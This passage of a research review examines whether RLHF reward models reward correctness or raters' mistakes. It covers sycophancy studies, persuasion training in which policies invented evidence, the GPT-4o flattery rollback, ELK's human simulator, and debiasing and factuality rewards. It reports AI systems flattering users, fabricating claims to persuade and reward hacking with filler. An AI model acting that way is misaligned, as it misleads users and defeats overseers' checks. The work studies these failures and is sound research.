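Shapira and colleagues also worked out that whether preference data produce such a reward depends only on comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, specifically on the average log-odds of raters choosing agreement. Suppose raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine out of ten such pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is dangerous. The log-odds for the first nine pairs add up to 3.6 and the tenth subtracts 4.6, so the average favors correction. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly would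 score corrections higher on average, even though raters usually preferred agreement.

They suggest, but didn't test, that the preference for agreement should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions. Someone who believes that Sydney is Australia's capital may say so in the prompt and then reward an answer that confirms it, whereas an independent rater may know better.

They measured how often existing reward models favor agreement with users' mistakes. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion, or had the user question the policy's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, open reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score than the corrections.

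The team then used a simpler kind of optimization called best-of-N, in which a policy writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. On the large minority of prompts where the reward model had favored agreement, raising N made sycophantic answers more common and so reduced truthfulness. It had the opposite effect on the rest.

The best-of-N result is largely expected, since the same reward model's scores sorted the prompts and selected the answers. It wasn't guaranteed, because the two steps used answers from different language models. The answers used for sorting came from a model told to agree or to correct, and they might have been unlike anything a policy would write by itself. The result shows that score gaps measured on such artificial answers can predict which way a policy will move, but it doesn't show why the gaps exist.

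### Rewarding nothing but persuasion

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied a more extreme case, in which persuasion was the goal of training rather than a side effect. The language models they trained acted as prosecutors in criminal cases tried at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence. Another language model played a juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three rounds. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the increase in that probability.

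With a skeptical juror who started at 10%, training increased the average shift from 49 to 86 points for the smaller of two policies and from 37 to 86 for the larger. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Fabrication also increased in simulated house sales and nutrition advice, which the policies hadn't trained on.

In 8,800 conversations, Wei and colleagues compared the juror's final probability with the methods the prosecutor had used, adjusting for the case, the policy and the prompt. Logical arguments were among the methods most strongly associated with conviction, as were misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and pressing the juror to change its mind. These are correlations, so some methods may have appeared in conversations that were already going well for the prosecutor. Like the reward models in the QuALITY task, the reward in this study had no term for accuracy,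 so training could strengthen whichever successful methods the policy found most easily.

The juror was a language model, and a human might have been harder to persuade with invented evidence. The setup also differs from ordinary RLHF, where raters usually try to reward good answers and no one rewards the policy for changing their minds. The comparison is useful because it shows the effect of training on visible persuasiveness when nothing else in the reward limits it.

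### When ChatGPT's users gave the feedback

OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

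OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

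The mechanism Shapira and colleagues describe explains why a small change in how signals are combined can have a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a sycophantic answer 0.3 lower than an honest one and the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 higher. The honest answer comes out ahead by 0.05 if the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.5, but the sycophantic answer leads by the same amount if the weight is 0.7. Strong optimization would then push the policy toward sycophantic answers instead of honest ones, although the combined reward has hardly changed.

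The update also passed most of OpenAI's checks before release. It did well on the standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers found its behavior "slightly off", but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and chose to rely on the users' response. Wen and colleagues had warned that a persuasive model may also fool developers who spot-check it. In this case, the expert testers noticed something that the approval figures hadn't shown. Flattery is probably easier for an expert to notice than a subtle error in a long argument.

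The case is limited evidence about reward models. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and described its explanation as an early assessment. It published no reward scores or measurements of factual accuracy. Most of the behavior it described was emotional, such as validating anger, and can't be marked correct or incorrect. The case does show that approval can rise in real use while answers get worse by the developer's own standards. Chandna and colleagues, who doubt the QuALITY result, accept that user feedback has led production systems to mislead people, but think feedback from hired annotators may have different effects.

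### Working backward from a policy to its reward

Shapira and colleagues' formula for the trained policy can also be solved for the reward. For two answers A and B to the same prompt,

r(A) − r(B) = (1/β) × ln(new odds of A over B / original odds of A over B)

In the Sydney example, agreement rose from 20% to 40% at β = 5. The odds of agreement therefore increased by a factor of about 2.7. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, and dividing by 5 gives the score gap of about 0.2. Under ideal conditions, we can work out exactly how the reward ranked a policy's answers by comparing the policy's behavior before and after training, without access to the reward model.

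Real training rarely meets these conditions. It usually stops before reaching the best solution, and a habit learned on some prompts can spread to others where the reward doesn't favor it. The invented claims in Wei and colleagues' house sales are an example, since no reward for house sales existed. If developers combine several signals, as OpenAI does, the formula gives only their weighted sum. A policy also provides almost no information about how the reward model would score answers it never produces.

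A policy may fail to become more accurate even with a good reward model, because a reward model that always recognizes the right answer can't teach much to a policy that can't find it. The original QuALITY result is therefore weak evidence that preference-trained reward models ignore correctness, since most of the policy's excerpts didn't contain the answer. Evidence of what the policy knows is just as important for interpreting false claims. Wei and colleagues asked their policies whether claims the policies had invented were true, and the policies often said they were. The policies became worse at recognizing the same inventions as training went on, and they made more mistakes when asked in the middle of a trial. An increase in false claims after training therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the reward taught the policy to state what it represents as false.

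An increase in accuracy is more informative. The rise to 72% in the reanalysis shows that, among the answers the policy wrote, correct ones tended to score higher, which is the correlation sense of tracking correctness from the beginning of this report. It doesn't show that the reward model checked the answers against the story. With the full text available, a policy arguing for the correct option can find real quotations and a consistent explanation, while one arguing for the wrong option has to leave things out or invent them. A reward model that scored only argument quality could therefore also have raised accuracy. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to give the reward model the story and pairs of equally well-written arguments, with genuine quotations on both sides, and see whether it still scored the correct one higher.

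## Does a reward model follow the truth or its raters' mistakes on new cases?

If raters chose the true answer in every training pair, we can't tell from the data whether a reward model will follow the truth or the raters on questions where the two differ. Since 2023, researchers have found some reward models that were more accurate than their labels and others that copied or even extended the labels' mistakes. Still others followed neither the truth nor the raters, and gave higher scores to longer answers or familiar wording, which happened to fit the training data. The result depends a lot on the data, and sometimes on a handful of examples.

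### Two reward models with the same training loss

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault to illustrate the problem. An AI system runs the vault's defenses, people check on a diamond through a camera, and a separate component learns from their answers to report whether the diamond is still there. In the training examples, any theft is plain to see, so people always answer correctly. Later, someone steals the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond, and people watching see nothing wrong. The AI system predicted what the camera would show, so its internal state should contain information about the tampering.

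Christiano and colleagues distinguished two things the reporting component might have learned to do. A *direct translator* translates the system's internal state into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what people would believe if they saw the camera image. Both give correct answers on every training example, but only the direct translator reports the hidden theft.

For a reward model, the knowledge encoded in the pretrained network takes the place of the AI system's internal state. Take the earlier example of raters who are 70% sure that Australia's capital is Sydney, and suppose they all know the capital of France. The two kinds of reward model would then give these scores:

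| Answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris (France) | 1 | 1 |
| Lyon (France) | 0 | 0 |
| Canberra (Australia) | 1 | 0.3 |
| Sydney (Australia) | 0 | 0.7 |

If the training data contain only questions like the one about France, both have the same loss, and more such data won't separate them. Only cases where truth and appearance disagree can, like the middle rows of the four-cell design described earlier.

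Once raters make mistakes in the training data, the loss favors the human simulator. How strongly it does so is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose raters pick the wrong answer in a share ε of the pairs, and each reward model scores its preferred answer higher by a gap g. A correct prediction of the rater's choice costs ln(1 + e^−g) and an incorrect one costs ln(1 + e^g), which is exactly g more. The direct translator's average loss is therefore higher by

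ε × g

If raters make mistakes in 1% of pairs and the gap is 3, the difference is 0.03. This pulls a network steadily but weakly toward those mistakes, so it might first learn the rule that explains the other 99% of pairs.

Christiano and colleagues were looking for any way in which training could fail, so their argument doesn't say how likely a human simulator is.

### From Python to US history

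In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied what reward models learn when several rules fit the training data equally well. They set up 69 shifts, each with one dataset for training and another for testing. Their main reward model was built on LLaMA-30B, a language model released in early 2023.

Some of the shifts were large changes of subject. After training on Python programming tasks, the reward model picked the better answer to questions about US history 84% of the time. This was 87% of the accuracy the same network reached when the team trained it directly on history questions. The model may have learned a general rule, such as favoring answers that do what the prompt asks.

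Other shifts separated that rule from its rivals, and there the same kind of training often failed:

| Training data | Test | Accuracy | Accuracy after training on similar test questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python tasks | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 58.8% | 93.9% |
| Python tasks | Requests for a wrong answer to a science question | 42.4% | 95.2% |
| Mathematics | Prompts that offer a reward for disobeying | 45.6% | 91.9% |
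| Pattern puzzles | Trick questions with a tempting wrong answer | 13.2% | 100% |
| Pattern puzzles | Questions where an answer could repeat the user's mistake | 94.4% | 96.8% |

(Guessing gives 50%.)

In the best-known trick question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. On such questions, the model trained on pattern puzzles picked the wrong answer 87% of the time. Its training data contained no trick questions, so it can't have learned this from raters' mistakes about them.

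GENIES tests instruction following, which isn't always the same as tracking the truth. In the second row, a reward model fails by picking the true answer when the user asked for a false one. The model trained on Python did this 58% of the time, yet it also picked the misconception in 41% of cases in the first row. A direct translator of facts would not have picked the misconception, and a simulator of attentive raters should not have picked the true answer in the second row, because the user obviously asked for a false one.

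The last column may overstate what the network could do beforehand. Clymer and colleagues trained it on up to 650 examples to get those figures, and trick questions of one type tend to share a solution, so the training may have taught the network the trick. They point out this weakness in their measure.

### Do reward models just favor predictable wording?

One rule that needs no training is to pick whichever answer the original language model assigns a higher probability as a continuation of the prompt. Clymer and colleagues found that their reward model agreed with this rule more often than it picked the right answer (70% of test examples versus 66%).

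This also makes the strong result on US history less impressive. There are far more ways to answer a question badly than well, so good answers tend to be more predictable. On the shifts that changed only the subject or format, training improved on the no-training rule by an average of just 7% of what the network was capable of.

There is little evidence that the reward model learned predictability as a shortcut, although predictable answers were usually the better ones in training too. If it had, it should have relied on predictability more when the shortcut had worked better in training, but the correlation was only 0.2. When Clymer and colleagues trained on data in which the predictable answer was usually wrong, the reward model's accuracy no longer rose with the shortcut's accuracy, but it didn't fall either. They suggest instead that features common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable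 persona, are easier to learn in training, though they consider their evidence for this weak.

Common misconceptions appear often in text. A reward model that favors familiar text could therefore look like a human simulator on questions about those misconceptions without representing anything about what its raters believe.

### Reading the answer from inside the network

If the network encodes which answer is better but training ties the score to something else, it may help to read that information from the network's internal activity without changing the network. The best such method in GENIES, called Mass Mean Shift, averages the activity for good answers and for bad answers in the training data, then finds the direction from the bad average to the good one. Of two new answers, it picks the one whose activity lies further in that direction.

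On the 15 hardest shifts, ordinary training recovered 4% of the network's capability beyond the no-training rule, and Mass Mean Shift recovered 12%. A method that matched the network's full capability would have scored 48%. Mass Mean Shift was still close to chance or below it on six of the 15 shifts.

More than half of the method's advantage comes from one test, the shift in answer length. The better answer was always the shorter one in the training pairs and always the longer one in the test pairs. The ordinary reward model got almost every test pair wrong, which means it had learned to pick the shorter answer. Mass Mean Shift got roughly 60% right. That is a big improvement, but most of it comes from no longer picking the shorter answer, since random guessing would get 50%.

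### Better than the labels, then worse

The labels in GENIES were mostly right. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI's Superalignment team, tested what happens when labels are often wrong. The researchers trained a small language model on a task, used it to label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels. The small model stands in for fallible raters. The researchers hoped its labels would be good enough to indicate what the task is, and that the larger model would then do the task as well as it can, even where the labels are wrong.

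They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

share recovered = (student − labeler) / (ceiling − labeler)

Here "labeler" is the small model's accuracy, "student" is the larger model's accuracy when trained on the small model's labels, and "ceiling" is the larger model's accuracy when trained on the correct labels. A larger model that copied every mistake the small model made would score 0.

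On a set of standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. In reward modeling, using the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, models trained on a weaker model's labels usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

When the student was much larger than the labeler, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before it had seen all the training examples once. The fall therefore can't have come from memorizing repeated examples. The student was getting better at predicting the labeler's labels, including the wrong ones. If the team had been able to stop training at the best moment, the students would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap. The weak pull in the formula above would produce this rise and fall if the student learns the intended task first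 and the labeler's particular mistakes later.

Larger student models copied fewer of the labeler's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. This is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to human raters. Pretraining probably teaches a large language model little about the mistakes small models make, but the pretraining text is full of human misconceptions, so human mistakes could be much easier to imitate.

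For reward modeling, "correct" also meant agreeing with OpenAI's human raters. A student that recovered the whole gap would have predicted those raters' preferences as well as possible, including their preference for wrong answers that sound good. The experiment is an analogy for learning the truth from fallible humans, but it uses human preferences as the truth.

### Replications with open models

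Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, repeated the reward-modeling experiment with open models and public data. Their labelers had 1 to 2 billion parameters and their students 8 billion. These are the results for ordinary training on three datasets about helpfulness:

| Models | Dataset | Labeler | Student | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | HelpSteer3 | 74.0% | 75.7% | 79.3% |
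| Llama | Anthropic's helpfulness data | 69.5% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Llama | UltraFeedback | 74.9% | 76.7% | 77.3% |
| Qwen | HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | 72.7% | 79.2% |
| Qwen | Anthropic's helpfulness data | 71.1% | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Qwen | UltraFeedback | 77.0% | 76.6% | 77.4% |

With three more harmlessness datasets included, students beat their labelers in nine of 12 cases. The Llama students recovered from 32% to over 100% of the gap, far more than OpenAI's did, but two of the three Qwen students in the table did worse than their labelers. The percentages also become meaningless when the gap is tiny. In the fifth row, the ceiling is only 0.26 points above the labeler, so a gain of 0.45 points counts as recovering 173%.

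Le and colleagues then tested each student on the other datasets in the same category. On average, students scored 6.37 points lower than a reward model trained on correct labels from the test dataset. Reward models trained on the training dataset's original labels still lost 5.22 points, so the small model's mistakes added only 1.15. But the datasets reflect somewhat different preferences, so a reward model that perfectly learned those in one dataset would still lose points on another. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's data, and GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback.

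Most of the 1.15-point extra loss from weak labels may be avoidable. It fell to 0.23 points when Le and colleagues penalized student models whose internal representations drifted far from those of the pretrained model. This fits the idea that the pretrained network already contains much of what is needed to judge answers, and that training on flawed labels partly overwrites it.

### Learning exceptions by heart

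A reward model can also fit its raters' odd choices by memorizing individual pairs, without learning any rule from them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this by training the same reward model 25 times on different parts of a dataset, with each pair included in 20 runs and left out of five. If the model gives a user's choice a probability of 90% when it has trained on that pair and 30% when it hasn't, it has probably memorized the pair.

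The study used two collections of conversations in which users compared the answers they received. In one of them, PRISM, 21 different language models had written the answers, and which model wrote an answer was one of the best predictors of the reward model's behavior. The reward model wasn't given this information, so it must have recognized the models' styles. It learned that users tend to prefer certain models, applied this to new pairs, and memorized the cases where a usually popular model lost. Similarly, it favored longer answers and answers that did what the user asked by default, and had to memorize cases where people chose a short answer or a refusal.

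Recognizing which model wrote an answer is a useful shortcut as long as the better model is usually right, but it would lead the reward model to score a popular model's false answer too high. In the other dataset, the reward model memorized the choices of a group of users the researchers recruited in a second wave, which is even less likely to help elsewhere.

Verhoeven and colleagues used a small reward model with 1 billion parameters, although a check with a larger one gave similar results. Their analysis shows which features go along with memorization but not which ones cause it. The datasets also have no answer key, so the memorized exceptions may include both raters' mistakes and cases where a rater noticed that the longer answer was wrong. Mistakes memorized as exceptions would do little harm on new questions, but a reward model that memorizes its raters' best-informed choices this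 way would lose the information that could teach it to value correctness over length.

### A thousand pairs of bad advice

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, found that reward models can generalize from content at least as far as from style. They further trained two Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers to requests for either medical or financial advice. One answer in each pair gave sound advice and the other harmful advice, and the labels always favored the harmful one. The answers had similar lengths and numbers of hedges, so neither feature could reveal which answer was harmful.

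In one pair, a 27-year-old with $11,000 of credit card debt has a new employer that matches pension contributions. The sound answer recommends contributing enough to get the full match before paying down the card. The harmful answer recommends skipping the match, claiming that the card's interest costs more in a month than the match provides in a year. The interest is actually about $200 a month, and the match is worth several thousand dollars a year.

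Before this training, neither reward model ever scored the harmful answer higher on the test pairs, which a different language model had written. Afterwards, the Llama-based model favored harmful advice in most cases, even in areas it hadn't trained on, such as law, sports and home repairs:

| Further training | Favors harmful advice in seven other areas (average) | Favors harmful answers to open-ended questions |
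| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0.5% |
| Medical advice, harmful answer preferred | 86.0% | 16.9% |
| Financial advice, harmful answer preferred | 97.3% | 36.9% |

As a control, the researchers trained the model to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers. It then favored harmful advice in 9.5% of all test pairs, so the training procedure alone explains little of the effect. The control pairs weren't matched for length or hedging. Puri and Prakash note that harmful answers also tend to be more reassuring, which may account for the 9.5%. A reassuring tone might have contributed to the main result too, but it seems unlikely to explain a shift from 0% to 97%.

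Before the narrow training, sound answers scored about 37 points higher than harmful ones on average. Training on politeness shrank this lead to 3 points, and training on harmful advice turned it into a deficit of 3 to 4 points. Most of the shrinking happened in the first 10 of 63 training steps, when the model still ranked nearly all pairs correctly. Narrow training on any topic seems to reduce the differences between scores, and a fairly small further change is then enough to reverse the ranking.

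A reward model must be able to distinguish harmful advice from sound advice to favor the harmful advice this consistently. That ability let the effect of the bad labels extend to new subjects, because the model could detect what the favored answers had in common. A network that encoded less about good advice might have learned only a preference specific to credit cards.

The reversal had limits. On the factuality test in RewardBench 2, the Llama-based model's score fell from 84.4% to about 77%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing, so it had not learned to prefer false statements in general. It also still picked the safer answer on most of the benchmark's safety questions. It probably learned something closer to "prefer confident bad advice". The labels were wrong in every pair, which would not happen with human raters, so the experiment can't show the effect of a realistic share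 of mistakes.

### A mixture that depends on the data

The results fit best with a third possibility, that a reward model follows a mixture of rules rather than consistently following either the truth or its raters' beliefs. Which rule decides a particular score would depend on how well each one fits the training labels and how easily the network can learn it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews nearly 200 proposals for getting a direct translator, similarly predicts that for one family of proposals, the best solution in practice would translate directly in some places and imitate humans in others.

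GENIES contains some of the clearest evidence that training data determine which rule a reward model follows on new cases. On questions where an answer could repeat the user's mistake, the model trained on pattern puzzles was right 94% of the time. The same network trained on a broad mix of ordinary instructions was right about 42% of the time, judging by the published figures. When the team replaced six of the roughly 650 ordinary examples with examples of the tested kind, accuracy rose dramatically. But the preference for short answers persisted even when 10% of the training examples contradicted it. So a few informative comparisons can change some of the rules a reward model follows, but not all of them.

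The mixture hypothesis can explain almost any result after the fact, so it is useful only if one can predict the mixture before testing the model. Some evidence suggests this is possible. Across the 69 shifts, the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter reward model had a correlation of 0.95 with that of the 30-billion-parameter model, and the correlation for a 3-billion-parameter model was 0.74. Developers could therefore try a dataset on a small model first. However, these models are close in size, and larger ones may represent human mistakes more easily.

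None of these experiments trained a reward model on a realistic share of *human* factual mistakes and then tested it on new questions where people make the same kind of mistake. Capitals would be a convenient subject, because people often assume that a country's largest city is its capital. Researchers could train a reward model on questions about many countries, with raters' mistaken preference for Sydney included, and then test it on New Zealand, whose largest city is Auckland and whose capital is Wellington:

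| What the reward model learned | Australia (mistake in the training data) | New Zealand (new question) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The truth | Canberra | Wellington |
| What raters believe | Sydney | Auckland |
| The truth, plus memorized exceptions | Sydney | Wellington |

The third reward model would look like a human simulator to anyone who checked it only on its training questions. Researchers could gradually add more countries that raters get wrong and see how many it takes before a reward model starts to prefer Auckland.

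## Can preferences for surface features be removed, and does correctness then decide the score?

Researchers can largely remove a reward model's preference for some surface features, including hedging and length, sometimes without retraining it. But this doesn't guarantee that correctness then decides the score. Some corrections only move the errors to other answers, and in one experiment a length penalty made a policy more confident and less accurate. Rewards based on fact-checked claims or answer keys depend less on raters' tastes, but a policy can still earn them without becoming more truthful.

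### Deleting a direction

A reward model converts an answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and its final layer combines them into the score. Fein and colleagues correct the activations just before that last step. For hedging, the procedure is:

1. Write the answers to several hundred questions twice, once plainly and once with a hedge in front.
2. Run both versions through the reward model, and average the activations separately for hedged and plain answers.
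3. Subtract the plain average from the hedged one and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that points from plain answers to hedged ones.
4. For each new answer with activations h, remove the part that lies along p by computing h − α(p · h)p. With α = 1, nothing is left along p.
5. Let the unchanged final layer compute the score.

Suppose the final layer of a tiny network gives a weight of 2 to an activation that represents correctness and −3 to one that represents hedging. A hedged correct answer then scores 2 − 3 = −1, below the 0 that a plain wrong answer scores. Without the hedging activation, the hedged correct answer scores 2, but a hedged wrong answer now ties with a plain wrong one. An ideal scorer would score the hedged wrong answer higher, so removing the activation completely isn't ideal either.

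After the correction, hedging the correct answer lowered Skywork-Qwen-8B's accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, down from 23.1, and it changed accuracy by no more than 4 points in any of the five reward models. The corrected Skywork-Qwen-8B even showed a weak form of the ideal pattern, favoring the hedged version of a wrong answer in 60% to 70% of cases, depending on the question set, and the plain version of a correct answer in 56% to 74%. The second range probably overstates the pattern, because it covers only questions where the plain correct answer had already outscored the wrong one.

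In their test of stated confidence, Fein and colleagues deleted one direction for each confidence level (low, medium and high). The table shows the correlation between the confidence level a reward model favored and whether it had picked the correct answer.

| Reward model | No correction | Half strength (α = 0.5) | Full strength (α = 1) | Too strong (α = 1.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
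| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The full correction doubled the correlation in the first model but removed most of it in the other two. In those two models, the deleted directions must have carried some information about whether confidence was justified, along with any general preference for confident answers. At α = 1.5, the correction overshoots and reverses part of the activations. A developer would therefore need questions with known answers to choose the correction strength for each model.

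Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the corrections and between 69.3% and 70.1% afterwards. So the corrections did little damage, but they didn't make the reward models noticeably better at judging ordinary answers either.

The method failed when applied to agreement with users. On exam questions, the method reduced how often the AllenAI model switched from a correct answer to a user's wrong suggestion, from 50.0% to 36.2%. But when the model had ranked a wrong answer first and the user suggested the correct one, it switched to the correct answer only 37.2% of the time, down from 82.6%. On arithmetic, the model favored wrong suggestions more often after the method was applied (88.7%, up from 75.6%).

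A simple classifier had trouble using reward models' activations to distinguish agreement with a mistaken user from agreement with a correct one. Given one example of each, it identified which was which between 49% and 77% of the time, depending on the reward model. No single direction in the activations seems to contain only the harmful kind of agreement.

### Errors that move elsewhere

A correction can look very successful on a test of the bias it targets. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* includes results for an earlier method that estimates how scores depend on length and subtracts that part. These are its effects on the reward model FsfairX in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the richer style in hard comparisons and the correct answer has it in easy ones:

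| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original scores | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| After the length correction | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

Hard accuracy rose by 30 points, easy accuracy fell by 29, and the average stayed the same. The reward model had gone from favoring long answers to favoring short ones.

When a developer suppresses one feature, training can also push the policy toward another that the reward model favors, which Lamparth calls reward bias substitution. For example, in the toy reward model that gives 1 point for correctness, 0.8 for confidence and 0.5 for length, a long, hedged, correct answer scores 1.5 and a short, confident, wrong one scores 0.8. If a developer subtracts 1 point from long answers, the correct answer drops to 0.5 and loses to the wrong one, which still gets 0.8 for confidence.

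Lamparth trained a small Llama policy against Skywork-Llama-8B with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, running each setting four times.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (guessing: 0.5) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
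| Correct answers to open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the changes. Confidence rose because hedges add words, which the penalty discourages, and because the reward model already scored hedged answers lower.

It's less clear why accuracy fell. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, which suggests that the policy still encoded the facts. It may have stopped working through open-ended questions before answering. In that case, brevity would have caused the drop in accuracy, and the higher confidence would be a separate side effect.

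Lamparth also proves that no test on a fixed collection of answers can reliably distinguish a real improvement from a substitution, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. A policy writes different answers once the reward changes, and those answers depend partly on its habits before training. Developers therefore have to let a policy optimize the corrected reward, then measure the correctness of its answers and any features they didn't target. Lamparth surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, including Fein and colleagues' paper, and none reported enough to rule out a substitution. Even a thorough test can rule one out only for the features it measures.

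### Altered answers and adaptive edits

The corrections so far require someone to name the unwanted feature. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, instead named the qualities that a reward model should follow. Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of pairs to the preference data:

- A language model picks a quality that matters for the question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in that respect. The better version is the winner.
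- Two answers appear under an unrelated question, and the label is a tie. Neither answers the question, so training pushes their scores together regardless of differences in style.

With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1% to 85.5%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds comparisons unrelated to the question, reached 83.5%. More than half of Crome's improvement came from safety questions, which barely test factual accuracy. On the harder chat questions, Crome did worse than RRM (65.8% against 69.2%). The ties seemed to help, since every version of Crome with some kind of tie beat the version without any.

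Crome's main weakness is that it relies on a language model to determine what counts as a better answer. If that model encodes Sydney as the capital of Australia, it may replace Canberra with Sydney in a correct answer and treat the change as an improvement. The language model also inserts the errors, and the reward model could learn to recognize those while missing many of the errors a policy makes naturally.

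*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also edits trained reward models, but it chooses the corrections for each new dataset. It covers seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. For each, it finds a direction in the activations and changes the final layer's weights to reduce that direction's influence. It chooses the correction strength that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy too much on ordinary preference data.

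Given a new collection of answers, BiasReducer ranks the features by how strongly the scores vary with each one and how much each correction would change the scores. It then applies up to four corrections. It doesn't need to know which answers are better. These are the averages for five reward models:

| Test | Original | RRM | BiasReducer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
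| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The largest improvement is on Arena-StyleConflict, which consists of 1,000 pairs where a voter preferred the shorter answer even though the other had at least as much formatting. The original reward models did much worse than chance on these pairs. The correction removed a misleading preference, but on average the corrected models predicted the voters' choices only about as well as chance. In the first two tests, the better answer always has the plainer style, so a correction that made a reward model dislike long answers would also do well on them, as it did with FsfairX. The limit on how much accuracy can be lost on ordinary preference data gives some protection against this.

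Liu and colleagues also trained two policies against a corrected reward model. One averaged 285 words per answer, compared with 331 under the original reward model, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated its answers slightly higher (4.53 out of 10, up from 4.29). The other also wrote shorter answers, with no change in quality. Both became less sycophantic. But this comparison doesn't include confidence or factual accuracy, the two things that got worse under Lamparth's length penalty.

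Liu and colleagues didn't compare BiasReducer with Crome directly. BiasReducer takes less compute because it changes only the final layer, but it can correct for only the seven features on its list. Crome requires retraining, but it could also reduce preferences that nobody has thought of.

### Paying for supported claims

Developers can compute the reward from the facts instead of correcting a reward model. Wen and colleagues' policies became more accurate when the reward came from an answer key, but most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key. Some methods split longer answers into separate claims and check each one against search results or an encyclopedia.

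In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama 3.1 8B with five methods for improving factual accuracy. They tested all five in the same way, including on requests for biographies and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Method | Claims per biography | Claims with support | Claims with support and relevant | Correct on TruthfulQA |
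| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 17.0% |

None of the methods was clearly better than the original model. FAITH had the highest share of supported claims because it wrote almost nothing. It was built for short questions, and its reward accepts any answer contained in the expected answer, which favors short answers. Its training examples were also very short, so the reward may not be the only reason for the short output. KnowRL had the opposite result on biographies, with more claims but a smaller share of them supported.

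FactGRPO's reward has a more subtle problem. If an answer makes T claims and S of them have support, the main part of the reward is

S / (1 + T)

An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 scores 8/(10 + 1), or 0.73. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises the score to 18/(20 + 1), or 0.86. A separate relevance term was too weak to prevent this, and Amatya and colleagues found that the reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims.

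There is little evidence of actual exploitation, although they describe this as reward hacking. Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at the low end of the 36% to 46% range for all the methods that wrote at length, so training had not made its policy more prone to filler than the others. However, the policy was trained for only a tenth of the steps used in the original paper, and longer training could still produce more filler.

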